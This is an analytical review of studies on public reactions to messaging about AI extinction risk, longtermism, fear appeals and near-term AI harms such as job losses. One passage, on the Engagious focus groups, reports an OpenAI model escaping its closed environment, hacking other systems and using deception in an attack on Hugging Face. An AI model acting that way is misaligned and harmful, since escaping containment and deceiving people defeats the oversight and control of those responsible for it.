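The study of causes showed about 1,400 American adults short descriptions of eight causes, without their names. For each cause, participants were randomly shown either a moderate wording or one meant to be more controversial, so about 700 people saw each version. The moderate wording for AI was about making it safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one mentioned threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the controversial wordings less, but the difference varied widely. It was large for factory farming, where the controversial version called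 for campaigns against eating animal products. There was no clear difference for pandemics, even though the controversial wording mentioned the destruction of humanity.

Such language evidently doesn't always put people off. Rethink Priorities suspected that, after Covid, it sounded less alarmist when used about pandemics than about other threats. The study can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction" on support for AI safety, because the two AI descriptions differed in other ways too. For example, only the moderate one mentioned regulation.

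The study of about 2,100 Americans tested names and descriptions separately and together. Among names alone, "global catastrophic risk reduction" came just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security" did rather badly, and "longtermism" was especially unpopular. Most of the less familiar names did better once people read what they meant, apparently because many had given a neutral answer to a phrase they didn't understand. Longtermism was the exception, and it was also the item people most often picked as their least favourite and least often as their favourite.

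This result counts against MacAskill's guess about weak longtermism, since the description called influencing the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time", which is close to his definition. But the description also placed that future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". People may find that phrase colder than one about their children's children.

In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated broad ideas and specific causes, each presented with a name and a description. AI safety averaged 6.00 out of 7, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Pandemic preparedness scored about the same as AI safety, while effective altruism and climate action scored close to effective giving. Longtermism's average was still mildly favourable, since the middle of the scale is 4.

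Rethink Priorities used the ratings to estimate which of two items people would choose, though nobody actually made these choices. About 78% would prefer AI safety to longtermism, and about 70% would prefer effective giving, the next-lowest-rated item, to longtermism. AI safety would beat global catastrophic risk reduction by only 51% to 49%.

Global catastrophic risk reduction is a broad idea and did as well as AI safety, so specific causes were not always more popular than broad ideas. Those two also came top when people said which topic they would like to learn more about, and longtermism again came last. Pandemic preparedness did much worse on this question than on liking, perhaps because people felt they already knew enough about pandemics.

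Before publishing the results, Rethink Priorities opened six markets on the forecasting site Manifold, and traders got only two right. They correctly predicted that Americans would prefer "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security", and "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". But they wrongly expected the British to like effective giving more than AI safety or pandemic preparedness, and effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction. They also wrongly expected people to be more curious about pandemic preparedness than about AI safety.

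The traders' odds, which ranged from 62% to 72%, implied about four correct answers of six. Still, six questions are too few to show that the traders had no insight, since someone tossing a coin would get two or fewer right about a third of the time. The questions were also selective, because Rethink Priorities opened markets only on differences it already knew were statistically significant.

### What the ratings leave open

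Rethink Priorities cautioned against relying heavily on these pilots. The sample sizes were limited, and the two studies that included longtermism each used only one description per idea. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction gave concrete examples (pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids), while the one for longtermism gave none. The word "longtermism" may also be a problem, because an "-ism" sounds like an ideology. People's written comments could help decide between these explanations. Rethink Priorities planned to publish an analysis of such comments, but it was still a draft in March 2025, according to the project's fundraising page on Manifund, *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*.

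The design also encouraged people to compare the items, because each person rated several. Someone who came across only one of these names in real life might react to it differently. Liking a name also doesn't mean accepting the argument behind it or wanting to join a movement, and a longtermist argument might persuade people who dislike the word "longtermism".

The next published studies tested slogans for effective altruism. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) describes two surveys, of 1,453 and 1,006 American adults, that Rethink Priorities ran to help the Centre for Effective Altruism choose wording for its website. In the larger survey, taglines with some form of "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book, did worse than the others. The smaller survey used two pairs of taglines that differed only in that phrase. In both pairs, people preferred the version with "doing the most good",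 were more likely to support it, and were more interested in learning more. Moss later wrote on Manifund that the next studies would probably compare messages about AI with more general ones about effective altruism.

The commenter David Manheim worried that choosing words for their immediate appeal might not serve the movement's longer-term aim of changing how people think about life and charity. Moss replied that all the taglines had already been judged suitable on grounds such as accuracy, so popularity could reasonably help decide between them. Manheim found this reasonable but was still uncomfortable with "the most good" as a goal, even if the phrase was more popular.

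Moss's defence works less well for names for the cause. "Global catastrophic risk" includes disasters that humanity would survive, so advocates who adopt the phrase because people like it also change what they are talking about. A listener might back better hospitals and vaccine stockpiles and feel that they had dealt with the problem, but for many longtermists the most important difference is between a catastrophe that leaves survivors and one that doesn't.

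### How much worse is extinction than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and 99% dead than between 99% and 100%. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because only the last 1% of deaths would end humanity's future.

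Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and these participants then said which difference in badness was greater. The researchers described people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100% dead.

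Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, any survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long and almost perfect future. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

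| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. The zebra and sterility results suggest that people focus on the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people already has most of the victims that extinction would. In the American sample, the effect of the sterility version was just short of statistical significance. People also seem to overlook the future unless someone mentions it, since a short reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

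The utopia result is harder to interpret. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research, wondered whether this version was "leading the witness", because its description of the future emphasised how much extinction would destroy. It also questioned how much quick, hypothetical choices by online participants can reveal. It thought the result shows, at most, that people don't strongly resist the argument.

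The advocates' answers may help explain why arguments from future generations often fail to persuade. The gap between advocates and the public is huge, although only 28 advocates answered the plain version of the question, and Schubert and colleagues had deliberately recruited people who put existential risk first. An advocate who finds it obvious that extinction is far worse than near-extinction is usually talking to someone who disagrees. Alexander's opening doesn't depend on that judgement, because it concerns deaths that people already care about. But no one has shown that the people who disagree with Parfit are also the ones who dislike longtermism.

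### Caring about extinction without putting it first

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in the United States and China. They follow up on the earlier study but do not repeat its comparison between 80% and 100%. When Americans saw a list of possible reasons why extinction would be bad, those they endorsed most strongly included the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. So people care about future generations, at least when someone mentions them. This fits the effect of the reminder in the earlier study, and it suggests that "longtermism" is a bad name for a concern many people share.

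However, other results are awkward for Alexander and Nanda as well as for longtermists. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to deserve top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. Nanda was writing about what effective altruists should do, not what governments should put first, but his 1% is far below the chance most of these people would require. The answers date from 2022 to 2024, and people's estimates may have risen since.

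Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of the participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. Thinking about the city lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the participants asked about the city gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare and education than the others did.

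In another experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10–15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Much of the case for preventing unlikely but enormous disasters depends on this calculation, whether or not it counts future generations. The training changed neither the probability that people required nor the priority they gave to extinction. It did lower the median estimate of how likely extinction was, from 12% without the training to 5% with it, which is the opposite of what an advocate would want.

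## Does a direct warning of extinction change minds?

Warning people that AI could kill everyone usually makes them rate that danger somewhat higher. Researchers and advocates have tested such warnings since 2022, and nearly all the tests found this effect. The exception is a small survey that paired the warnings with counterarguments. The changes in the best experiments were modest. Those experiments measured beliefs within minutes of the warning, so they can't show whether the same people later ranked AI above healthcare or wrote to a senator.

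### Experiments with a control group

The strongest evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

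The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Ratings rose each time, but the effect is hard to state as a single number because, as a share of the range, it was about half as large on the ten-point scale. The five-point question also mixed what AI could do with what it will do, by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm.

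The experiments gave little support to the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, so the warnings raised a fairly low estimate of existential risk without making extinction people's main worry about AI.

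Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested whole articles instead of headlines. She randomly split 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles described AI's rapid progress and warned that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

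The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. After reading the frightening article, 9% of people called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and only a third as many as in the control group called it "extremely low". Each group had about 300 people, so the 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Johanna posted her results, overstated this result by claiming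 that hope creates greater support for regulation. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles also expressed slightly stronger intentions to look up more information or start a conversation about AI risk.

Since Johanna used only one article for each tone, any other difference between the articles could have produced these results. One commenter raised this, and Johanna had already warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Her finding about perceived risk is the most reliable, because every measure of existential risk showed the same pattern.

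### Bigger numbers from weaker designs

The studies that advocates are most likely to quote had no control group. *Paper Summary* describes an early one by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of these risks. In December 2022 it surveyed ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Each group answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI and extinction. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

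A second round followed in April 2023, with seven items and 350 Americans. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, a *Time* essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down advanced AI development, raised the average estimate by 11 points. Another *Time* article, co-written by the Observatory's director, raised it by about 4. Only 50 people read each item, so a gap between the best and worst of seven such small tests may be due to chance rather than to blunt warnings working better.

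Both rounds have the usual weaknesses of before-and-after tests without a control group, and the Observatory's scoring added another. It asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and recorded greater awareness if they added AI to the list or moved it up. In the first round, 40% of participants did so on average, but people who list AI after reading an article about AI and extinction may only be remembering the article. For the percentage question, the Observatory counted a rise as an effect and a fall as no effect, so even random answers would look like persuasion.

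*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a report by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, shows how random the answers can be. In four polls, AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or largely powerless. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. Counting only the rises would make it look as if the arguments had persuaded one reader in five. If people were equally likely to move up or down, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide between rises and falls about one time in fifteen.

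Some of the answers made little sense. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People using a slider changed their answers more often, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from bottom at raising estimates but third from top for how compelling people found it.

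Asking people whether a text changed their minds gives the most favorable results. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his own friends and relatives, one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson did not ask for their views beforehand. Three of his five answer options expressed more concern, one no change and only one less, which made it easy for participants who wanted to be agreeable to report more concern.

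Wilson's data can't show how much any of the four texts changed people's minds. He concluded that they had a moderate effect on concern, citing a Cohen's f (a standard measure of effect size) of 0.228, but that figure measures how far the four texts' results differed from each other, and the differences were not statistically significant. The figure would be the same if all four texts had raised concern by an extra point.

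The most recent test took place at a public lecture in March 2026, when Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the hour-long event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

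The median rose much further, from 50% to 70%, but partly because of how the answers were grouped. People chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used each range's midpoint, so the median can rise 20 points when a few people move up one range. 61% of respondents did not change their answer. They were also an unusual audience, since they had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present.

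The table puts the studies in order of how well they can show that a warning caused a change.

| Study | People | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Random control group, three experiments | Up 0.25–0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Random control group, one article per tone | "Extremely high" risk: 9% after the frightening article, 2% without |
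| AI Impacts | About 570 | Before and after, with a dummy argument | Up 1.3 points in the main poll |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 in the first round | Before and after | Up 6.8 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Before and after, at a talk people chose to attend | Up 6.4 points |
| Wilson | 100 | None | 79% said they were more concerned |

The average changes in the before-and-after tests are broadly similar to the best experiment's result. A rise of 6 or 7 points out of 100 resembles a rise of 6–7% of a five-point scale, although the questions differ too much for a close comparison. The much larger figures, such as 79% or 40%, are the share of people who changed their views at all, or said they had, rather than the size of the change.

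Even the better studies may overstate what a warning would do today. Several recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey website. One commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary warned that Prolific's American users are liberal and well educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, which helps. Most of the tests also reached people for whom the idea was fairly new, and awareness has since grown. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks how many Americans name AI, without prompting, among three possible causes of extinction. The share was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, of 300 people.

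At Harvard, the talk seemed to have much more effect on people who were new to the argument. Attendees who said they had previously heard only a little about it raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. Those who had heard a great deal moved by 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to show a trend. All these groups had started with similar estimates. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have decided that they had known little because they had just changed their minds. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the talk gave people information, because those who already knew the argument had less to learn.

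### What makes the danger believable

In the first AI Impacts poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. The polls did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so something else about the first 40 could explain the reversal. The result is still worrying for campaigners, because tests normally show people a warning on its own, while in public life an opponent usually replies.

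The Harvard event also included counterarguments, and estimates still rose. For example, the moderator, Greg Kestin, asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The difference may be that Soares was there to answer. One commenter on the AI Impacts results suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would be cheap to test properly.

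Advocates often appeal to the experts who share their fears. In the AI Impacts poll, this argument was the worst at raising risk estimates. Participants read that experts gave substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction. A commenter suggested that the number lowered people's estimates, which is quite plausible since the median participant had started at 11%. Wilson's text on expert opinion also mentioned 5%, but he didn't ask readers for percentages, and they reported about as much added concern as readers of the other texts.

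A similar appeal failed with conservatives in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

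Then details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and used deception. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with this story. Most participants had never heard it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

The comparison was not controlled, because the second script differed in other ways, including by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and different people heard it in different weeks. Engagious gives no figures for the change, but its explanation fits the other results. The arguments that did best for AI Impacts were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing catastrophic tools. Arguments about a new kind of agent did less well. Wilson's readers reported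 the largest change after a story in which small, realistic failures gradually grew into a loss of control, though his samples were too small to establish a difference. In all three cases, people seem to have wanted to know how the world they knew could lead to the catastrophe.

In Engagious' first round, people supported the six safety measures they heard about, such as a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaign that only wants support for a law may therefore not need to convince people that extinction is a risk.

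### Fear works better with a remedy

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly ones meant to persuade people to brush their teeth, stop smoking or accept a vaccine. According to an influential 1992 account by Kim Witte, people first consider how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them, and they ignore the message if the threat seems minor. If it seems serious, they ask whether the suggested remedy works and whether they could carry it out. They try to deal with the danger if they think so, but if they see no remedy, they try to get rid of their fear instead by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever brought it up.

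In a small 1965 experiment at Yale by Leventhal, Singer and Jones, people were more likely to act on a warning when it came with a practical plan. Students read booklets about tetanus that urged them to get an injection. Some also received a campus map marking the health centre, with suggestions for fitting a visit into their week. About 28% of the students with the plan got the injection, compared with 3% of those without it. More gruesome booklets frightened students more but made little difference to whether they got the injection.

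Much larger samples support a milder version of the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who saw such a message would score above the average of those who did not. Messages worked better when they also assured people that the remedy was effective and that they could carry it out. Messages without that assurance still helped on average, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

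It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Most of those studies concerned things people can do for themselves, whereas protection from superintelligence requires a law or, more likely, an agreement among several governments. A citizen has to believe that it would work, that campaigners could win it, and that one more supporter would make some difference. The truck driver already accepted that AI was dangerous, but he told reporters that there was nothing he could do to control it.

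Johanna's results give some support to the idea that belief in a remedy matters here too. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, and she attributes at least part of its effect on support for regulation to these beliefs. Fear was also associated with greater support for regulation, so it did not work against belief in a remedy. However, she controlled which article people read but not what they believed. People who already favoured regulation probably also thought it would work, which alone would create a link between the two answers.

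The Engagious groups had doubts about the remedy, and more alarm would not settle those doubts. Conservatives accepted government action grudgingly, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men thought that rules would constrain America but not China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. An advocate facing these audiences would do better to explain how an inspection would work than to repeat the warning of extinction.

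Some people object to frightening the public at all. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, who was planning a similar project, did not want to measure success by how many people had a new nightmare. The Observatory's representative replied that people have a right to know. He had found the subject distressing after hearing a talk about it but never regretted hearing it, and he said he knew nobody who wished they had not heard about climate change in the 1990s. That is a reasonable defence of telling people the truth, but it doesn't justify choosing the scariest wording because it scores best. Johanna, too, thought advocates should decide whether to raise people's sense of risk as much as possible or to a certain level.

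### Climate change and nuclear war

The largest comparison of messages about a global threat concerns climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The study measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting.

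Different interventions worked best for different outcomes. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Gloomy facts meant to evoke negative emotions raised willingness to share information by 12.1%. None of the interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it, perhaps in part because they had already taken up people's time. Most of the gains came from people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

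A campaign that chose its messages by how often people shared them would have picked gloom, but it should not have expected much effort in return. Johanna's experiment found a similar split on a smaller scale, with fear doing better on perceived risk and support for the pause but not on support for regulation. Asking whether fear or hope works better in general is therefore rather pointless, because the answer depends on which outcome advocates want.

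Even the messages that tested best may not work in a different form. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment where 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from an imagined person or child of the future. The letters did no better than the report at raising policy support or donations, and made no significant difference to support for any of eight specific policies. Writing a letter makes people put the reasons in their own words, which reading one does not. The comparison was also harder because the control group read about climate change too.

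On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film in which a nuclear exchange destroys Kansas City and the survivors sicken and die. Around 100 million people watched. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public. They attribute its success to experience, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki were real and millions of people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

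Despite the film's reputation, surveys taken just before and after the broadcast found little immediate change in what Americans thought about nuclear policy. Viewers already knew that nuclear weapons can kill millions of people, and ABC had promoted the film for weeks, so many had probably thought about the subject before the first survey. The network also followed the film with an interview with Secretary of State George Shultz, who defended the government's policy, and a debate among experts, so many viewers heard both the warning and a reply to it that evening.

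Opinion polls may miss a film's influence on a single powerful viewer. President Ronald Reagan saw The Day After before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Nobody can show that the film caused this, and Reagan also concluded in his diary that America needed a strong deterrent.

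### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that most people can take in a warning of extinction. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. On this view, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch the public's attention but then trigger these defences. People moved by such warnings would be unusual, and much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with them.

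The experiments on AI warnings do not fit well with the idea that most people reject reminders of death. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised belief in the risk, whereas rejection should have left it unchanged or lowered it. Johanna's most frightening article did the most to reduce the number of people who called the risk extremely low, though denial should have kept them at that answer. At Harvard, a talk based on the book whose title Trippenbach and colleagues use as their example changed newcomers' views the most. That audience was self-selected, but the participants in the two experiments had not come to hear about extinction.

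The evidence for terror management theory is weaker than its hundreds of published experiments suggest. In a typical study, some participants write about their own death and others about something less disturbing, and those who wrote about death then defend their country or culture more strongly. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated a classic experiment of this kind in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Americans who had written about death showed no greater preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it, even in laboratories that had used advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory objected to how the team had applied its planned rules for including data, and the project repeated only one experiment. Even so, the theory is weak support for the claim that most people cannot take in a warning.

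Even if the effect were reliable, its implications for AI would be unclear. Someone who defends their worldview more strongly might reject regulation if that worldview includes a dislike of government, while someone else might become more hostile to companies that want to replace human beings. The theory alone does not predict which response would be more common.

Trippenbach and colleagues have other evidence that warnings of extinction do poorly. Extinction ranked last among the themes in their message test, and public searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through 2025 despite heavy news coverage. Both results could have causes other than fear of death. People may rarely search for the term because they find the subject remote or implausible, as Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest. In the Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans naming AI as a cause of extinction rose almost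 fivefold in under four years, which is hard to explain if the public shuts the idea out.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Survey participants are expected to read what they are shown, but at home, people who dread thinking about death may be the quickest to scroll past a warning. To test this, researchers would have to let people choose among several headlines, including one about extinction, and record who opened that one and how long they stayed on the page.

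## Do nearer harms win a wider audience, and does it go on to care about extinction?

Advocates who doubt that the public will listen to warnings of extinction can open with nearer harms that AI may cause, such as job losses or chatbots hurting children. This only reduces existential risk if the people it attracts go on to support measures that would also prevent a catastrophe. Nearer harms do seem to interest more people, though most of the evidence concerns what people say they would do. No published study seems to have followed people who became worried about jobs or children to find out whether they later worried about extinction.

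### The argument for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues made the fullest case for this approach in November 2025. They argued that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, and they expected the result in Washington to suit the AI companies. They therefore wanted a public movement, and thought three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to create one.

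Besides the fear of death, they blame two features of how people think. People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling (ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand), so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves AI sounds like fantasy. People also engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Most parents find it easier to imagine losing a child than to imagine how a superintelligence might take over.

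In August 2025 news spread about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, as did searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then. Neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor that year's government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park had produced such a rise. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search figures are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation. Some people may also have looked up regulation only because news reports mentioned the family's lawsuit.

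Their other evidence is a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. These figures alone don't favour nearer harms, because Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls worry about losing control of AI. The researchers still needed to find out which worry would make people act.

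### Jobs first, extinction last

Their October 2025 MaxDiff survey included 18 messages, three on each of six themes. The 1,063 respondents picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The table shows how the themes did and which groups stood out.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
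| Children | High | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | People aged 25–34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst | People aged 35–44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18–24 ranked it fourth |

The abstract overstates the results when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and near the top in none, but the youngest adults put it above two other themes.

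Messages about AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality or mental health, which suggests that people are not interested only in everyday harms. Such weapons are one of the routes to catastrophe that advocates fear. People may object less to the scale of a disaster than to the idea of a machine causing it by itself. Consistent with this, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Advocates who want to talk about catastrophe might therefore do better to begin with human misuse than with AI turning against people on its own.

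Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score would have been zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. One clumsy message can therefore lower a theme's average a lot, and wording might have hurt the existential risk messages too. Trippenbach and colleagues made the messages similar in length and found that those about jobs and children did well whatever tactic they used, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole ranking. The messages about children also had the most consistent scores.

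Like any MaxDiff ranking, this one is relative, and it relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who reads that AI may replace accountants might therefore enrol in a course instead of signing a petition.

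The researchers have a stake in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and their paper recommends the strategy that the test supports. The result could still be right, but they chose the themes and the messages, and someone who preferred to talk about extinction would probably have written stronger messages about it. The test also predates the Hugging Face breach. Existential risk might still come last today, but it would no longer be a purely hypothetical danger.

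### How much wider is the audience?

Trippenbach and colleagues sorted the people in the five-country survey into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world. They recommend two of these groups as especially easy to mobilise, rather than suggesting that the jobs message go to everyone. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are an estimated 20 million well-educated people, mostly in mid-level office jobs, who use AI eagerly and fear that it will replace them. The "World Guardians" are about 31 million fairly affluent, somewhat older, progressive people who worry less about their own jobs than about what AI will do to society.

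Both groups are far larger than the AI safety field, but their members already vote, follow the news and take part in campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that worry about AI is part of a wider sense of grievance, which is strongest among less well-off people. The groups they think a campaign should approach first are therefore not the ones with the strongest grievances.

Fear for jobs is common among those people too. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a survey of just over 2,500 working-class voters, in which 73% worried that AI would cause job losses in the United States and 62% that it would affect them or people close to them. Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group, commissioned the poll to support its case for government action, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

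Mentioning AI may raise such figures. In a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, 56% of Americans were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason. The first figure should not be higher, because "any reason" includes AI. Some respondents were probably expressing dislike of AI more than predicting what would happen to their own jobs.

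### Does one worry push out another?

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi gave little support to the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. If anything, the extinction headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.12 points in the third. The increase in the third experiment was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

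The experiments don't show that worry also spreads in the other direction, from jobs to extinction. That inference is weaker, too. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has good reason to think it is powerful enough for lesser harms, such as replacing bookkeepers, but AI could replace every bookkeeper without ever becoming powerful enough to cause extinction.

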